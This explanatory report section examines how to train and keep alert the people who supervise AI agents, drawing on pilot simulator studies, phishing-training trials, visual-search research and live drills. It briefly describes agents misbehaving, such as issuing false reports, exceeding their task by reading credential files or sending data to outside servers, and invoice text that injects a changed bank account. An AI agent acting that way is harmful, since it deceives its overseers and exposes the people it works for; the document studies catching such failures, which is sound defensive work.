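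Simulator scores can rise just because learners get used to the controls or work out that every session contains about four planted failures, so a higher score is not yet evidence that practice carries over to new failures or to real work. Scores can even make the better of two courses look worse, as happened in an experiment with airline pilots.

### Pilots and unexpected failures

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators throughout their careers. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested the effects of this practice in a study summarised in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they were in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies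 came in unfamiliar forms.

Geven's explanation is that routine drills leave out the step of recognising an emergency. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail only has to carry out the response. Similarly, a supervisor in an exercise called "Spot the prompt injection" already knows which failure to expect.

All of Casner's pilots had trained in the usual way, so the study couldn't show whether another kind of training would have worked better. A later experiment in the Netherlands compared two kinds of training. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft largely unfamiliar to them. Each flew 14 short practice runs, about half an hour in all, with an engine or rudder failure in every run. Ten pilots heard in advance what would fail and practised each failure several times in a row in much the same form. The other ten faced the failures in mixed order, with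 varied timing and wind, and heard only that something would go wrong. After the first run of each pair, the instructors explained the failure and how to handle it, and the pilots then flew a different version.

During practice, the pilots with varied runs took longer to identify some of the failures, so the predictable course would have looked better judged by practice alone. In the main test, the pilots took off from a new airport, one engine gradually lost power, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Even with groups this small, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

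The pilots also faced an airspeed indicator that gave false readings. Neither group had practised this fault, and their performance did not differ measurably. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how an aircraft behaves when its engines pull unevenly, which they could apply to a new combination of failures. There was no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general, but with only ten pilots in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The pilots were tested soon after practising, so we don't know how long the advantage would have lasted.

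Trainers can also introduce variety too early. In an experiment on dismantling mines, learners who practised the procedures in mixed order from the start made the most errors on a new mine that needed an unfamiliar procedure. Learners who had practised with little variety were slowest when the test mixed the procedures they knew. A week later, both differences had disappeared. Beginners may therefore need to learn a basic check before trainers start to vary it, and a test on the day of the course can make varied practice look better or worse than it would a week later.

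Two other studies of pilots suggest what to put in the exercises. Landman (2023) concludes that pilots perform better if their training lets a stall (a sudden loss of lift) develop, although standard procedure is to respond as soon as they notice it. Pilots trained this way also recognised the signs of a stall better, but the difference just missed statistical significance. *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that letting pilots explore what an autopilot does may help the training carry over and prevent surprises. Supervising an agent is more like predicting an autopilot's behaviour than landing with a failing engine.

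The comparison with aviation has limits, because a failing engine turns the aircraft's nose, whereas an agent's false report looks just like a true one. But supervising agents is easier to simulate than flying in one respect. A pilot interviewed for *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* estimated that simulators recreate bodily illusions, such as a false sense of turning, only 10% to 15% of the time. A supervisor already works at a screen, so an exercise can look exactly like the job, although deadlines and months without failures are harder to reproduce.

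### Phishing tests at work

These pilots took their tests in simulators. The best evidence from ordinary workdays comes from simulated phishing. In a real phishing attack, someone sends emails meant to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organisations send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks sees a page that explains the trick. Security specialists call this embedded training, and researchers have studied it with tens of thousands of employees.

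*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most carefully controlled of these trials. The University of California San Diego's hospital system randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and, in 2023, sent each employee one imitation phishing email a month for eight months. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. In the other four groups, those who clicked got a lesson that was either a fixed page or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email that had just fooled them.

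Averaged over the ten different emails, about 14% of the control group clicked, compared with 12% of the trained groups, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email made far more difference:

| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
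| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

The average understates how much a lesson helped the people who saw one. Only employees who clicked got a lesson, and in a typical month only about 10% did. If a third of the trained employees had seen a lesson by the time of a typical email, a 1.7-point gap across everyone would mean a gap of about 5 points among that third. But the hospital's overall improvement was still only 1.7 points, and by the end 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

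Most people also ignored the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Within the interactive groups, those who had completed a lesson had 19% lower odds of later clicking than those who hadn't, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Ho and colleagues think the lesson probably helped, because completing a fixed page brought no such benefit. However, people had to answer every question to complete an interactive lesson, and fewer did so, so completing one may have been a stronger sign of carefulness than completing a fixed page.

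An earlier trial had a worse result. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half of them saw a training page whenever they fell for an imitation phishing email. That half clicked 3,593 times, and the other half 3,087 times. Among survey respondents who remembered the page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe. They may have concluded that the company was protecting them and become less careful.

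Reading the page was voluntary, and requiring people to finish the lesson might work better. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) sent simulated phishing emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies for a year, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to work. The share of emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

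The programme may not have caused this decline, because every employee was in it and there was no untrained group for comparison. The emails also changed from month to month, and their success rates ranged from zero to 36%, so an easier set of emails could have produced much of the decline.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another, and they credit the immediate feedback. But most of these people would not have repeated the mistake even if they had learned nothing. If every employee received ten emails, had a 5.1% chance of falling for each (the study's average), and learned nothing, about 32% would fall for exactly one (10 × 0.051 × 0.949⁹) and about 41% would fall for at least one (1 − 0.949¹⁰). So about 78% of those who fell for an email would do so only once.

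*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found that two compulsory courses at a U.S. financial technology company did not significantly change how many employees clicked on or reported an imitation phishing email. One was a video course with a quiz, and the other added interactive practice with about 20 sample emails. A small control group had no training until afterwards. Each of the 12,511 people who completed the study received one imitation email within three months. The click rate rose from 7% for emails that were easy to recognize as phishing to 15% for hard ones.

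The control group had only 462 people. If about one in ten clicked, the trial would probably have missed any benefit smaller than about 4 percentage points, such as the hospital's. The comparison between the two courses is more informative because each had about 6,000 people. If adding practice to the lecture had cut clicking by even 2 points, the trial should have detected it. The lack of a detectable difference is the most discouraging result for advocates of simulated practice, since these employees did complete the exercises.

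*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), another field study by Lain's group, offers an explanation. It links falling for phishing more to inattention than to lack of knowledge, and finds no benefit from forcing training on the most susceptible employees. Ho and colleagues cite a related finding that people who received lessons did no better than people who only got an email warning of consequences if they failed again. Lessons may help mainly as reminders, which would also help explain why their content mattered so little.

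### Learning the wrong thing from a failure

If lessons taught people to recognise a trick, those who had just fallen for it should do best when it came back. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, found the reverse in the records of 19,341 university employees, who received up to 17 imitation emails between 2016 and 2020. They listed the persuasive cues in each email, such as urgency, authority and curiosity, and measured the overlap between consecutive emails with the Jaccard index:

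*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Here *A* and *B* are the two sets of cues. If one email uses urgency and authority and the next uses urgency and curiosity, they share one cue out of three, so *J* = 1/3.

Employees who clicked on one email were more likely than others to click on the next, even though they had seen the lesson. The difference was 4.1 points when the two emails had no cues in common and 11.1 points when their cues were identical. People may have lasting weaknesses for particular tricks that a one-page lesson does not fix. The records can't show that the lessons made anyone worse, because everyone who clicked was sent to one. The effect of the click itself on later behaviour is also uncertain. The overall estimate is 7.1 points, but a method that accounts more conservatively for lasting differences between people gives 1.4.

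The design of the page seemed to matter. After pages with none of the features that Hydari and colleagues examined, the difference was about 6 points. It almost disappeared after pages that both appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb and urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email did slightly worse than plain ones. Only a handful of the 17 campaigns used each combination, so something else about those campaigns may explain the pattern. Still, the result fits Zeltser's preference for teaching a procedure over general suspicion. It also suggests that if an AI tutor simply annotates the fake invoice after each mistake, the learner may still not recognise the next one.

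### How quickly training fades

Ho and colleagues review earlier studies suggesting that security knowledge fades quickly. In some, scores on security quizzes rose right after training but returned to their old level within four to five months. In another, the gain from a single session disappeared after one month.

The hospital also required an annual security course. Ho and colleagues found no relationship between clicking and the time since the course, even among employees who had taken it more than a year earlier. If the course had worked and then faded, employees who had just taken it should have clicked less. A permanent benefit would produce the same result, but that is hard to believe given how quickly the quiz scores fell.

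Nobody knows whether skill at supervising agents would fade at the same rate. The skill might last longer if the supervisor uses it every day, but ordinary work with a reliable agent could weaken it.

### Games, and the difference between judgement and suspicion

Researchers have also built games that teach people to resist misinformation. Many are based on inoculation theory, the idea that exposure to weakened manipulation prepares people to resist stronger manipulation later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. Planting failures in a simulated agent is a similar approach.

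Henderson's doctoral thesis, *The Misinformation Game* (2025), tested a card game called *Fake News*, in which groups choose the parts of a misleading article that suit an assigned character. Before the game, right afterwards and again later, the 118 players judged how persuasive and reliable fake articles were. Their resistance to fake news did not improve significantly, although an earlier study of the same game had found a benefit. In interviews and observations, players seemed to learn from one another. If course staff had asked players only whether the game was useful, they would have missed the lack of significant improvement.

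Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Agents of Influence* describes better results from a spy-themed online game. In the game, 93 students aged 11 to 14 checked facts, traced images and evaluated sources. They became much better at telling true headlines from false ones after the first episode, but some gains had weakened by the second. The study had no comparison group, so the students may have improved partly because they had already taken a similar test. A larger randomised trial is planned.

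The Stanford study used both true and false headlines, and that choice matters. Suppose that before a game, a player rejects 60 of 100 false headlines and 20 of 100 true ones. Afterward, the player rejects 80 of the false and 40 of the true, but is still right about 140 headlines out of 200. Psychologists separate better judgement from greater suspicion with a measure called *d*′ ("d prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

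For a supervisor, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false block rate. The function *z* converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. The player's *d*′ is about 1.1 both before and after the game, so the game has only made the player more suspicious.

Most of the phishing results have the same weakness, because an employee who never opens a link at work gets a perfect score. Lain and colleagues did record which emails people reported. Of the 7,191 reported emails that were not part of the test, about half were harmless. Handling the reports took the company little work, because a filter sorted most of them and a person had to check only one or two a day. An unnecessary report does much less harm than an unnecessary refusal if someone can check the report quickly. That is a reason for supervisors to practise pausing an agent and asking a colleague, as well as approving and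 denying.

Henderson later designed a phishing card game with both malicious and genuine messages, so players also have to recognise the harmless ones, as in the invoice exercise.

### Why practice worked in some studies and not others

Sample size explains part of the difference. A trial that showed each person one email would need about 6,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the hospital's. A small study can detect only large effects, so some of the positive results from small studies may be due to chance. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) reports that customised lessons beat a commercial course, but it was a short university pilot and did not test how long the benefit lasted. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the difference between nine safe landings and two.

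The amount of practice also differed. The Dutch pilots spent half an hour flying, and the AutoCAMS students had an hour of practice with regular feedback. The median hospital employee spent 10 seconds or less on the lesson. But the amount of practice can't fully explain the results, because the employees in Rozema and Davis's study completed their training and still showed no measurable benefit.

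The remaining difference, and probably the most important, is what people were doing when the test came. The pilots only had to fly, while the employees were working through inboxes of mostly genuine emails. The AutoCAMS students were in between, since they had side tasks but spent the session watching one system. Practice seems to carry over better when people are already paying attention and need to know what to look for, and to help much less when they are hurrying through another task. No trial has varied both attention and training, so this is a judgement based on several different experiments.

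If this is right, training will suit some parts of a supervisor's job better than others. Approval prompts are like emails because they are frequent, usually harmless and interrupt other work. The phishing results suggest that a course on judging these prompts may not help much. Reviewing a plan, setting permissions or investigating a strange log is more like handling a fault in flight, because the person has stopped to think about that one thing. Exercises are more likely to help with these tasks.

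Changing what people see during the work can help more than giving them a lesson. Employees who saw a short warning above Lain and colleagues' imitation phishing emails clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 for those who saw none. A longer warning that listed reasons worked about as well. The company put these warnings only on its own test emails, though, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. Real warnings also appear on harmless messages, so they would probably be somewhat less effective.

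The comparison with phishing training is limited. Supervisors may take practice more seriously than employees do, because they have accepted responsibility for an agent and can see its history, whereas employees did not choose to inspect email. Supervision is also harder in one way, because evidence of an agent's failure may be spread over a long log instead of appearing in the few lines of an email.

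### Rules for exercises with agents

A trainer could copy the Dutch experiment's pattern almost directly. The learner first supervises an invoice agent without knowing whether anything will go wrong. After the run, the tutor explains the failure and shows the evidence that revealed it. The learner then supervises further runs in which the same failure takes different forms. For example, the bank account might be changed by hidden text in an invoice in the first run, a forged email from the supplier in the second, and an incorrect record in the company's own database in the third.

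Scenarios should vary in everything except the principle they teach. All three versions involve a new payee that no independent source has confirmed. If the account number is always the only thing that differs from the contract, learners will check only account numbers. Complete beginners should first practise the basic check a few times in one form, as the mine experiment suggests. After that, they should face different failures in mixed order, and some runs should contain no failure.

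Some runs should also continue after the learner misses something. Landman's pilots learned from feeling the stall develop. A learner who approves an overly broad permission could see what the agent does with it over the next 20 actions, then return to the moment of approval.

Everyone should get the review, including people who made no mistakes. The hospital taught only those who clicked, but hundreds of employees who hadn't clicked on the first seven phishing emails clicked on the eighth. The company should also set aside working time for the review and require answers to its questions, because most people will otherwise close the page.

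Each lesson needs to end with an action the learner can take, such as pausing the agent and calling the supplier. Reporting deserves separate practice. In Rozema and Davis's trial, someone reported the email before anyone clicked in between 36% and 55% of the groups that received a particular email. One supervisor who reports an agent's odd behaviour can likewise protect colleagues who would have missed it, provided the company passes the warning on.

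Trainers also have to keep the difficulty of their tests constant. The hospital could have cut its click rate from about 30% to under 2% by replacing the vacation email with the one about a login problem, without teaching anyone anything. For tests of agent supervision, the simplest solution is to write two sets of failures of similar difficulty. Half the learners take one set before the course and the other afterward, and the other half take them in the opposite order.

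### Testing transfer

A trial of these rules would compare varied practice with repetitive practice of the same length, and both with no practice. The general experiment proposed earlier could include these groups, but it would need more than one test date, such as the day of the course, a month later and six months later. Researchers could test different people on each date so that the tests don't serve as extra practice.

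Each test would contain practised failures in their original form, the same failures in a new form, and new kinds of failure. Varied practice should have its clearest advantage on the second group. An advantage on the third would be evidence of far transfer, which the Dutch pilots did not show. Researchers could also calculate *d*′ from the catch rate and the false block rate.

Measuring performance in real work requires live drills, which are failures planted in a person's actual work with safeguards to prevent harm. Supervisors should know that drills happen but not when. A drill might put a request to change a supplier's bank details into an ordinary queue, with the payment system set to reject the change whatever the supervisor decides. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a course, even those who skipped it. Otherwise, a course that mostly careful people finish will look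 effective even if it teaches them nothing.

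## Can trained people stay alert when dangerous actions are rare?

Supervisors can finish a course with good habits and then approve harmless actions for months. Exercises include many dangerous actions so that learners have something to find, but such actions are rare in ordinary work. A skill that seems effective in exercises may therefore help little at work, or supervisors may stop using it.

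### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

In the browser game mentioned earlier, players have one minute to approve or deny commands from an AI coding agent. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* presents it as a test of how well people can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones under time pressure. Some commands are routine, such as running a project's tests, and others would send the player's passwords to an outside server. After a mistake, the game freezes for a couple of seconds.

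The site later published results from more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players missed about a third of the threats overall, but fewer when a command looked dangerous. They missed 11.7% of openly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, and 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as reading files of login credentials. The command they missed most, "npm run analyze", runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that this script sent data to an outside server, yet 64.7% of players approved it.

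Players also blocked many harmless commands. For example, 45% refused to let the agent delete a folder of build output, which developers often clear. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five harmless commands. Another 7% approved every command.

Misses fell over the first few commands and then rose toward the end of the session, even excluding players who blocked everything. Players' attention may have faded, but they may also have rushed to answer a few more prompts before time ran out. Anthropic's study, in which catch rates also fell as prompts accumulated, is better evidence of fatigue.

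The one-third miss rate is not a reliable estimate for real supervisors. These players chose to play, many probably came from the technology forum Hacker News, and none risked losing anything. The time limit encouraged hasty answers, and some of the game's "correct" answers are disputed. For training, the most important difference from real work is that threats were common in the game, making up about 34% of the commands.

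### The same skill at two base rates

Suppose a learner stops 66% of dangerous actions, about the average in the game, and 10% of harmless ones. Suppose the learner then keeps these rates in a job where 0.1% of actions are dangerous. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the 10% is an assumption because scalex.dev gives no overall false block rate.

| Per 10,000 actions | 34% dangerous, as in the game | 0.1% dangerous |
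|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 3,400 | 10 |
| Dangerous actions stopped | 2,244 | about 7 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 660 | 999 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 77% | 0.7% |

Refusing an action is usually correct in the game, but at work the same person's refusals are wrong more than 99% of the time. For half of the refusals at work to be correct, the supervisor could block only about one in 1,500 harmless actions while still catching the same share of dangerous ones.

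Few people would keep refusing a thousand harmless actions to stop seven dangerous ones. The learner might cut the false block rate from 10% to 1% by refusing only the most suspicious actions. But if the learner is no better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones (*d*′ is still about 1.7), the catch rate drops from 66% to about 26%.

Whether that is a mistake depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In every 10,000 actions, the habit from the exercise stops about four more dangerous ones than the relaxed habit, but it also leads to about 900 extra refusals, or roughly 225 for each additional dangerous action stopped. That many interruptions are worth it to save a company's database, but not to save a scratch file. A course should therefore teach people to be strict about actions that could do serious, lasting harm and relaxed about the rest, rather than give one point for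 every threat, which teaches them to treat all threats alike.

### People miss more when there is less to find

Psychologists have studied this problem mostly by having people search pictures for objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Experience doesn't seem to prevent this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

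*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted considerably more evidence before reporting one, like the learner who refuses only the most suspicious requests. The shift was about 1.8 standard deviations. People's ability to tell targets from other objects, measured by *d*′, hardly changed, so a course that makes people better at recognising danger won't necessarily prevent the shift.

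The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Supervisors get something similar whenever they approve an action and nothing bad happens. The exact size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean some weak results went unpublished. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1%, so they provide little evidence about a job in which danger appears once in a thousand actions. Judging a command also differs from finding an object in a picture.

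In watch-keeping tasks with rare targets, people's performance often declines within 30 minutes, and within five to ten if the task is very demanding, according to *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss centre for security research. The newsletter cites a study in which airport screeners with a high workload detected less after ten minutes.

Becker and colleagues list remedies that failed, including making people wait before they answered and showing them which parts of a picture they had not looked at. Adding a second viewer has had mixed results. These findings suggest that redesigning approval prompts merely to slow people down may not work.

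Another attempt eliminated the effect by having people pick the object in every picture that looked most like the target. But the effect returned when researchers also asked whether the chosen object really was a target. Similarly, a manager who has to name the most suspicious of ten refunds might look harder and still approve it.

Wolfe and colleagues showed people bursts of pictures in which targets were common and gave them feedback. This was the only remedy they tried that improved the detection of rare targets, but it also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The effect of a burst, which is much like a short refresher course, wears off within a few dozen pictures, according to earlier studies cited by Chen and Howe (2016) in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. If the same were true of agent supervision, someone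 who reviews 40 actions a day could lose the benefit by the next morning.

This suggests that training before the job starts won't keep people expecting danger, and that something in the job itself has to. A course can still be useful, because knowledge of what to check may last longer than heightened suspicion. The AutoCAMS students who had experienced an early failure were still checking thoroughly two hours later.

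### Planting failures in real work

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people by deliberately putting mistakes in the AI advice they use at work. It defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. A fair drill therefore has to use a mistake the person could have caught.

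In the main example, doctors use an AI system to draft emails to patients. In about one email in a thousand, the system inserts a small but important medical error. If the doctor tries to send it, the software blocks the email and points out the mistake. The organisation then checks for unintended harm and explains the drill, so the doctor doesn't conclude that all AI advice is worthless. A doctor who keeps missing errors might take a course.

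At that rate, a doctor who sends 20 AI-drafted emails a day would see about five drills a year. That might be enough to remind doctors that errors happen, but it would provide very little evidence of how well each doctor checks. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with at least 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance, but they report no results.

A canary could make such drills safer. In computer security, a canary is a decoy that no legitimate task should touch, such as a fake password left in a file, and any attempt to use it sets off an alarm. A company could plant a request to send the fake password to an outside address. If a supervisor approves it, no real password is exposed. The alarm shows only that someone used the password, so the drill also has to record the supervisor's answer before the alarm sounds. This follows from how canaries work, but it doesn't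 show whether such drills would keep supervisors alert.

### Fake guns in real bags

Airports have run live drills on a large scale for years. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the threat was fake. If it was, the machine removes the fake image and the screener inspects the bag again.

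*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million fake threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The X-ray machines added a fake to the images of 2.9% of bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher at finding the fakes had nearly 50% higher odds of passing covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

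The scores are better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they would find. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, and their scores on the fakes were higher. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, looked for reasons for the difference. About one fake in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, but this raised detection by only about one percentage point. Easy bags had a larger effect, since the detection rate was about 10 points lower when the least cluttered bags were excluded. Failures planted in an AI agent's logs could likewise be too easy to spot if those logs were always short and tidy.

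Scores also take a long time to become reliable. Buser and colleagues found that comparing screeners even roughly took about 100 fakes each, and more once most screeners were finding over 90% of them. Decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, took more than 200 on average. At one drill per thousand emails, the doctor in the earlier example would need 20 years to reach 100.

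The airport's screeners found more of the fakes as the years passed, but they may have come to recognise the images. The study had no comparison group without projection, so it can't show whether the fakes kept people alert. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, and in which screeners said it made the work more engaging. These findings are encouraging, but outsiders can't easily check such results because performance data on the system are classified.

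### Whether planted targets improve detection

In controlled experiments, Becker and colleagues had university students search a screen for rare letters, such as a T among many Ls. In some sessions, the researchers added pictures that always contained a target and usually told the students afterward where it was. In one of the four experiments, the added pictures raised detection of the ordinary rare targets from 68% to 76%, with no measurable rise in false alarms.

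Planting extra targets helped people find only the kinds of target that were planted. When students had to look for both a T and an O but all the extra targets were one letter, they got no better at finding the other. The AutoCAMS students were also selective, checking the function they had seen fail. A company that plants only changed bank accounts should therefore expect its supervisors to watch for those changes rather than for other dangerous actions.

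This experiment also added targets much more often than the airport did. They made up a quarter of all the pictures, compared with 2.9% of bags at the airport. The extra targets worked even without feedback, apparently because students came to expect more targets. If so, a drill every few months may be too rare to change what people expect.

Planted targets seem to help less when real ones are hard to recognise. Chen and Howe asked volunteers to find blurry discs, which stood for tumours, and ignore similar discs with sharp edges. Planting extra targets raised the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%. The planted targets led to more correct detections than having two people view each image, but also more false alarms, with no convincing sign that people had become better at telling the discs apart. Only 14 people did the initial viewing, so the experiment could have missed a modest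 improvement.

Becker and colleagues' letters were easy to tell apart, so people mainly had to keep looking. Some agent failures are similarly easy to recognize, such as a bank account number that doesn't match the contract. Others are more like the discs, because the same command may be harmless in one project and disastrous in another. Drills will probably help more with failures like the mismatched account number. For ambiguous commands, they may mostly teach people to refuse more often.

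### Noticing an error and acting on it

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether experts could tell when *EduPanel*, an AI system that scores teaching videos, was wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had warned them that the system could be wrong, but had not told them that 26 of the scores in the analysis were planted errors.

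The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off on the five-point scale and 55% of those that were four points off. As with phishing emails, a company could improve its results just by making the test easier.

The experts revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. But the experts had already scored the videos without help, so keeping their scores was usually the right response to a bad suggestion. The study measured detection and doesn't show that people who notice an error fail to act on it. A live drill, like a simulated exercise, should also score what the supervisor does after noticing an error.

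### What drills cost

If a supervisor reviews 10,000 actions a year and a company plants failures at the airport's rate, the supervisor will see 290 drills. If 0.1% of actions are really dangerous, the supervisor will also see 10 of those. About 29 of every 30 actions that look dangerous will then be drills, so a supervisor who spots one may reasonably assume it is another test. At a bank, the supervisor could click "deny" and move on while a real thief tries again with the next invoice.

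The company can reduce this risk by requiring the same full response every time and revealing a drill only after the supervisor has finished. If the response includes calling the security team, someone on that team has to know which alarms are fake. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may make the opposite mistake and assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no fake. Airports also run covert tests with real objects, which give screeners a reason to keep looking.

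At two minutes each, the 290 drills would take about 10 hours a year. They may take up even more time by slowing the rest of the work. In another experiment by Chen and Howe, people who saw extra targets took an average of 23 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under the two-person system. A company wants this extra care, but it would slow the review of every harmless action.

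Drills also let an employer watch people closely and trick them. Hunter and colleagues warn that employees may become anxious, distrust good advice, or switch to AI tools that the company doesn't monitor. According to Buser and colleagues, some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A score from only five drills would mostly reflect luck, so it would be fairer to judge the team's results and use individual misses only for feedback, at least until each person has had a few hundred drills.

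Hunter and colleagues advise caution with live drills where decisions are urgent or irreversible, and would keep them out of real nuclear command. For drills with AI agents, the safest method is to change only the text of the approval prompt, as Anthropic's experiment did.

### A trial at work

To find out whether drills keep trained supervisors alert, a company could give everyone the same course and then randomly assign them to ordinary work or to work with drills. After six months, it would covertly plant a few test failures in both groups' work, some of a kind used in the drills and some of a new kind. The tests have to be separate from the drills because people who have met a hundred planted failures may have learned what the planted ones look like. The company would also compare how often each group blocked harmless actions, how long they spent on them, and how they responded to real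 alarms.

If drills raised the catch rate from 50% to 60%, the trial would need about 390 covert tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five tests per person, each group would need about 80 people, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be similar. Too many tests would themselves act as drills for the comparison group.

A third group should get no drills but far fewer harmless requests. If software could safely clear 9,900 of the 9,990 harmless actions in the earlier example and pass the other 90 to the supervisor along with all 10 dangerous ones, a tenth of the actions the supervisor saw would be dangerous, and none would be fake. Screening out routine actions did little to improve safety in Yan's experiment, so a shorter queue may not be enough, but it would take less of supervisors' time than drills.

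## What does an AI tutor add, and what can it teach wrongly?

None of the successful practice described so far needed an AI tutor. The AutoCAMS students and the Dutch pilots worked through scenarios researchers had written, and people gave them feedback. An AI tutor therefore has to teach better than a good written exercise with an answer sheet, without teaching mistakes the answer sheet would have avoided.

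### What AI adds to a written exercise

The most obvious advantage of an AI tutor is that it can supply new scenarios. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (Tripathi and Kapralos, 2026), a review of AI in training games, reports that learners can exhaust a fixed set of scenarios after a few repetitions and that each new one takes many hours to write. A supervisor who remembers which four invoices were bad learns little from repeating the exercise, but a language model can quickly write 40 new invoices.

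Software can also look up relevant passages in an organisation's own documents and give them to the model, so an exercise can use the organisation's real refund limits and approval rules. During the review, the learner can ask the model questions that the author of an answer sheet may not have expected, such as why a changed account number mattered when the supplier's name was right.

Fitting the difficulty to the learner is harder. Tripathi and Kapralos distinguish changing an exercise in response to a learner's results from working out why the learner went wrong. In the invoice exercise, a program that reacted only to the learner's false blocks might offer easier invoices, while a tutor that recognised the learner was suspicious of large payments would offer large, legitimate ones. A language model can often diagnose such a mistake from one conversation, but it needs other software to track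 what the learner has mastered over many sessions.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 study of 274 people learning mathematics, found no statistically significant difference in learning gains between AI-written and human-written help. If the same holds for supervisor training, the main benefits of AI-written help would be greater volume and lower cost.

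### What the trials of AI tutors found

The two best-known trials seem to contradict each other. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), Turkish high school students who practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot did worse on a later exam. But in a Harvard trial, students learned about twice as much physics from an AI tutor as they did in class. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes the preliminary results, and Kestin and colleagues published the trial in 2025.

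Newer trials tested other arrangements. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) let instructors build AI tools for their own courses. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors for the GRE, an admission test for graduate school. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) simply gave students ChatGPT.

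| Trial | Learners and subject | Comparison group | Result | Test without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 high school students, mathematics | Same problems, with books and notes | Plain chatbot: exam scores 17% lower. Tutor with safeguards: no measurable change | Yes |
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 university students, physics | Active-learning class | Average score of 4.4 with the tutor, 3.6 in class | Unclear |
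| Li and colleagues | 7,200 university students, applied science and mathematics | Classes that adopted AI a term later | 0.32 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) | Yes |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 students, one hour of GRE tutoring | Human tutoring, or none | 6.2 percentage points above no tutoring; equivalent to human tutoring | Yes |
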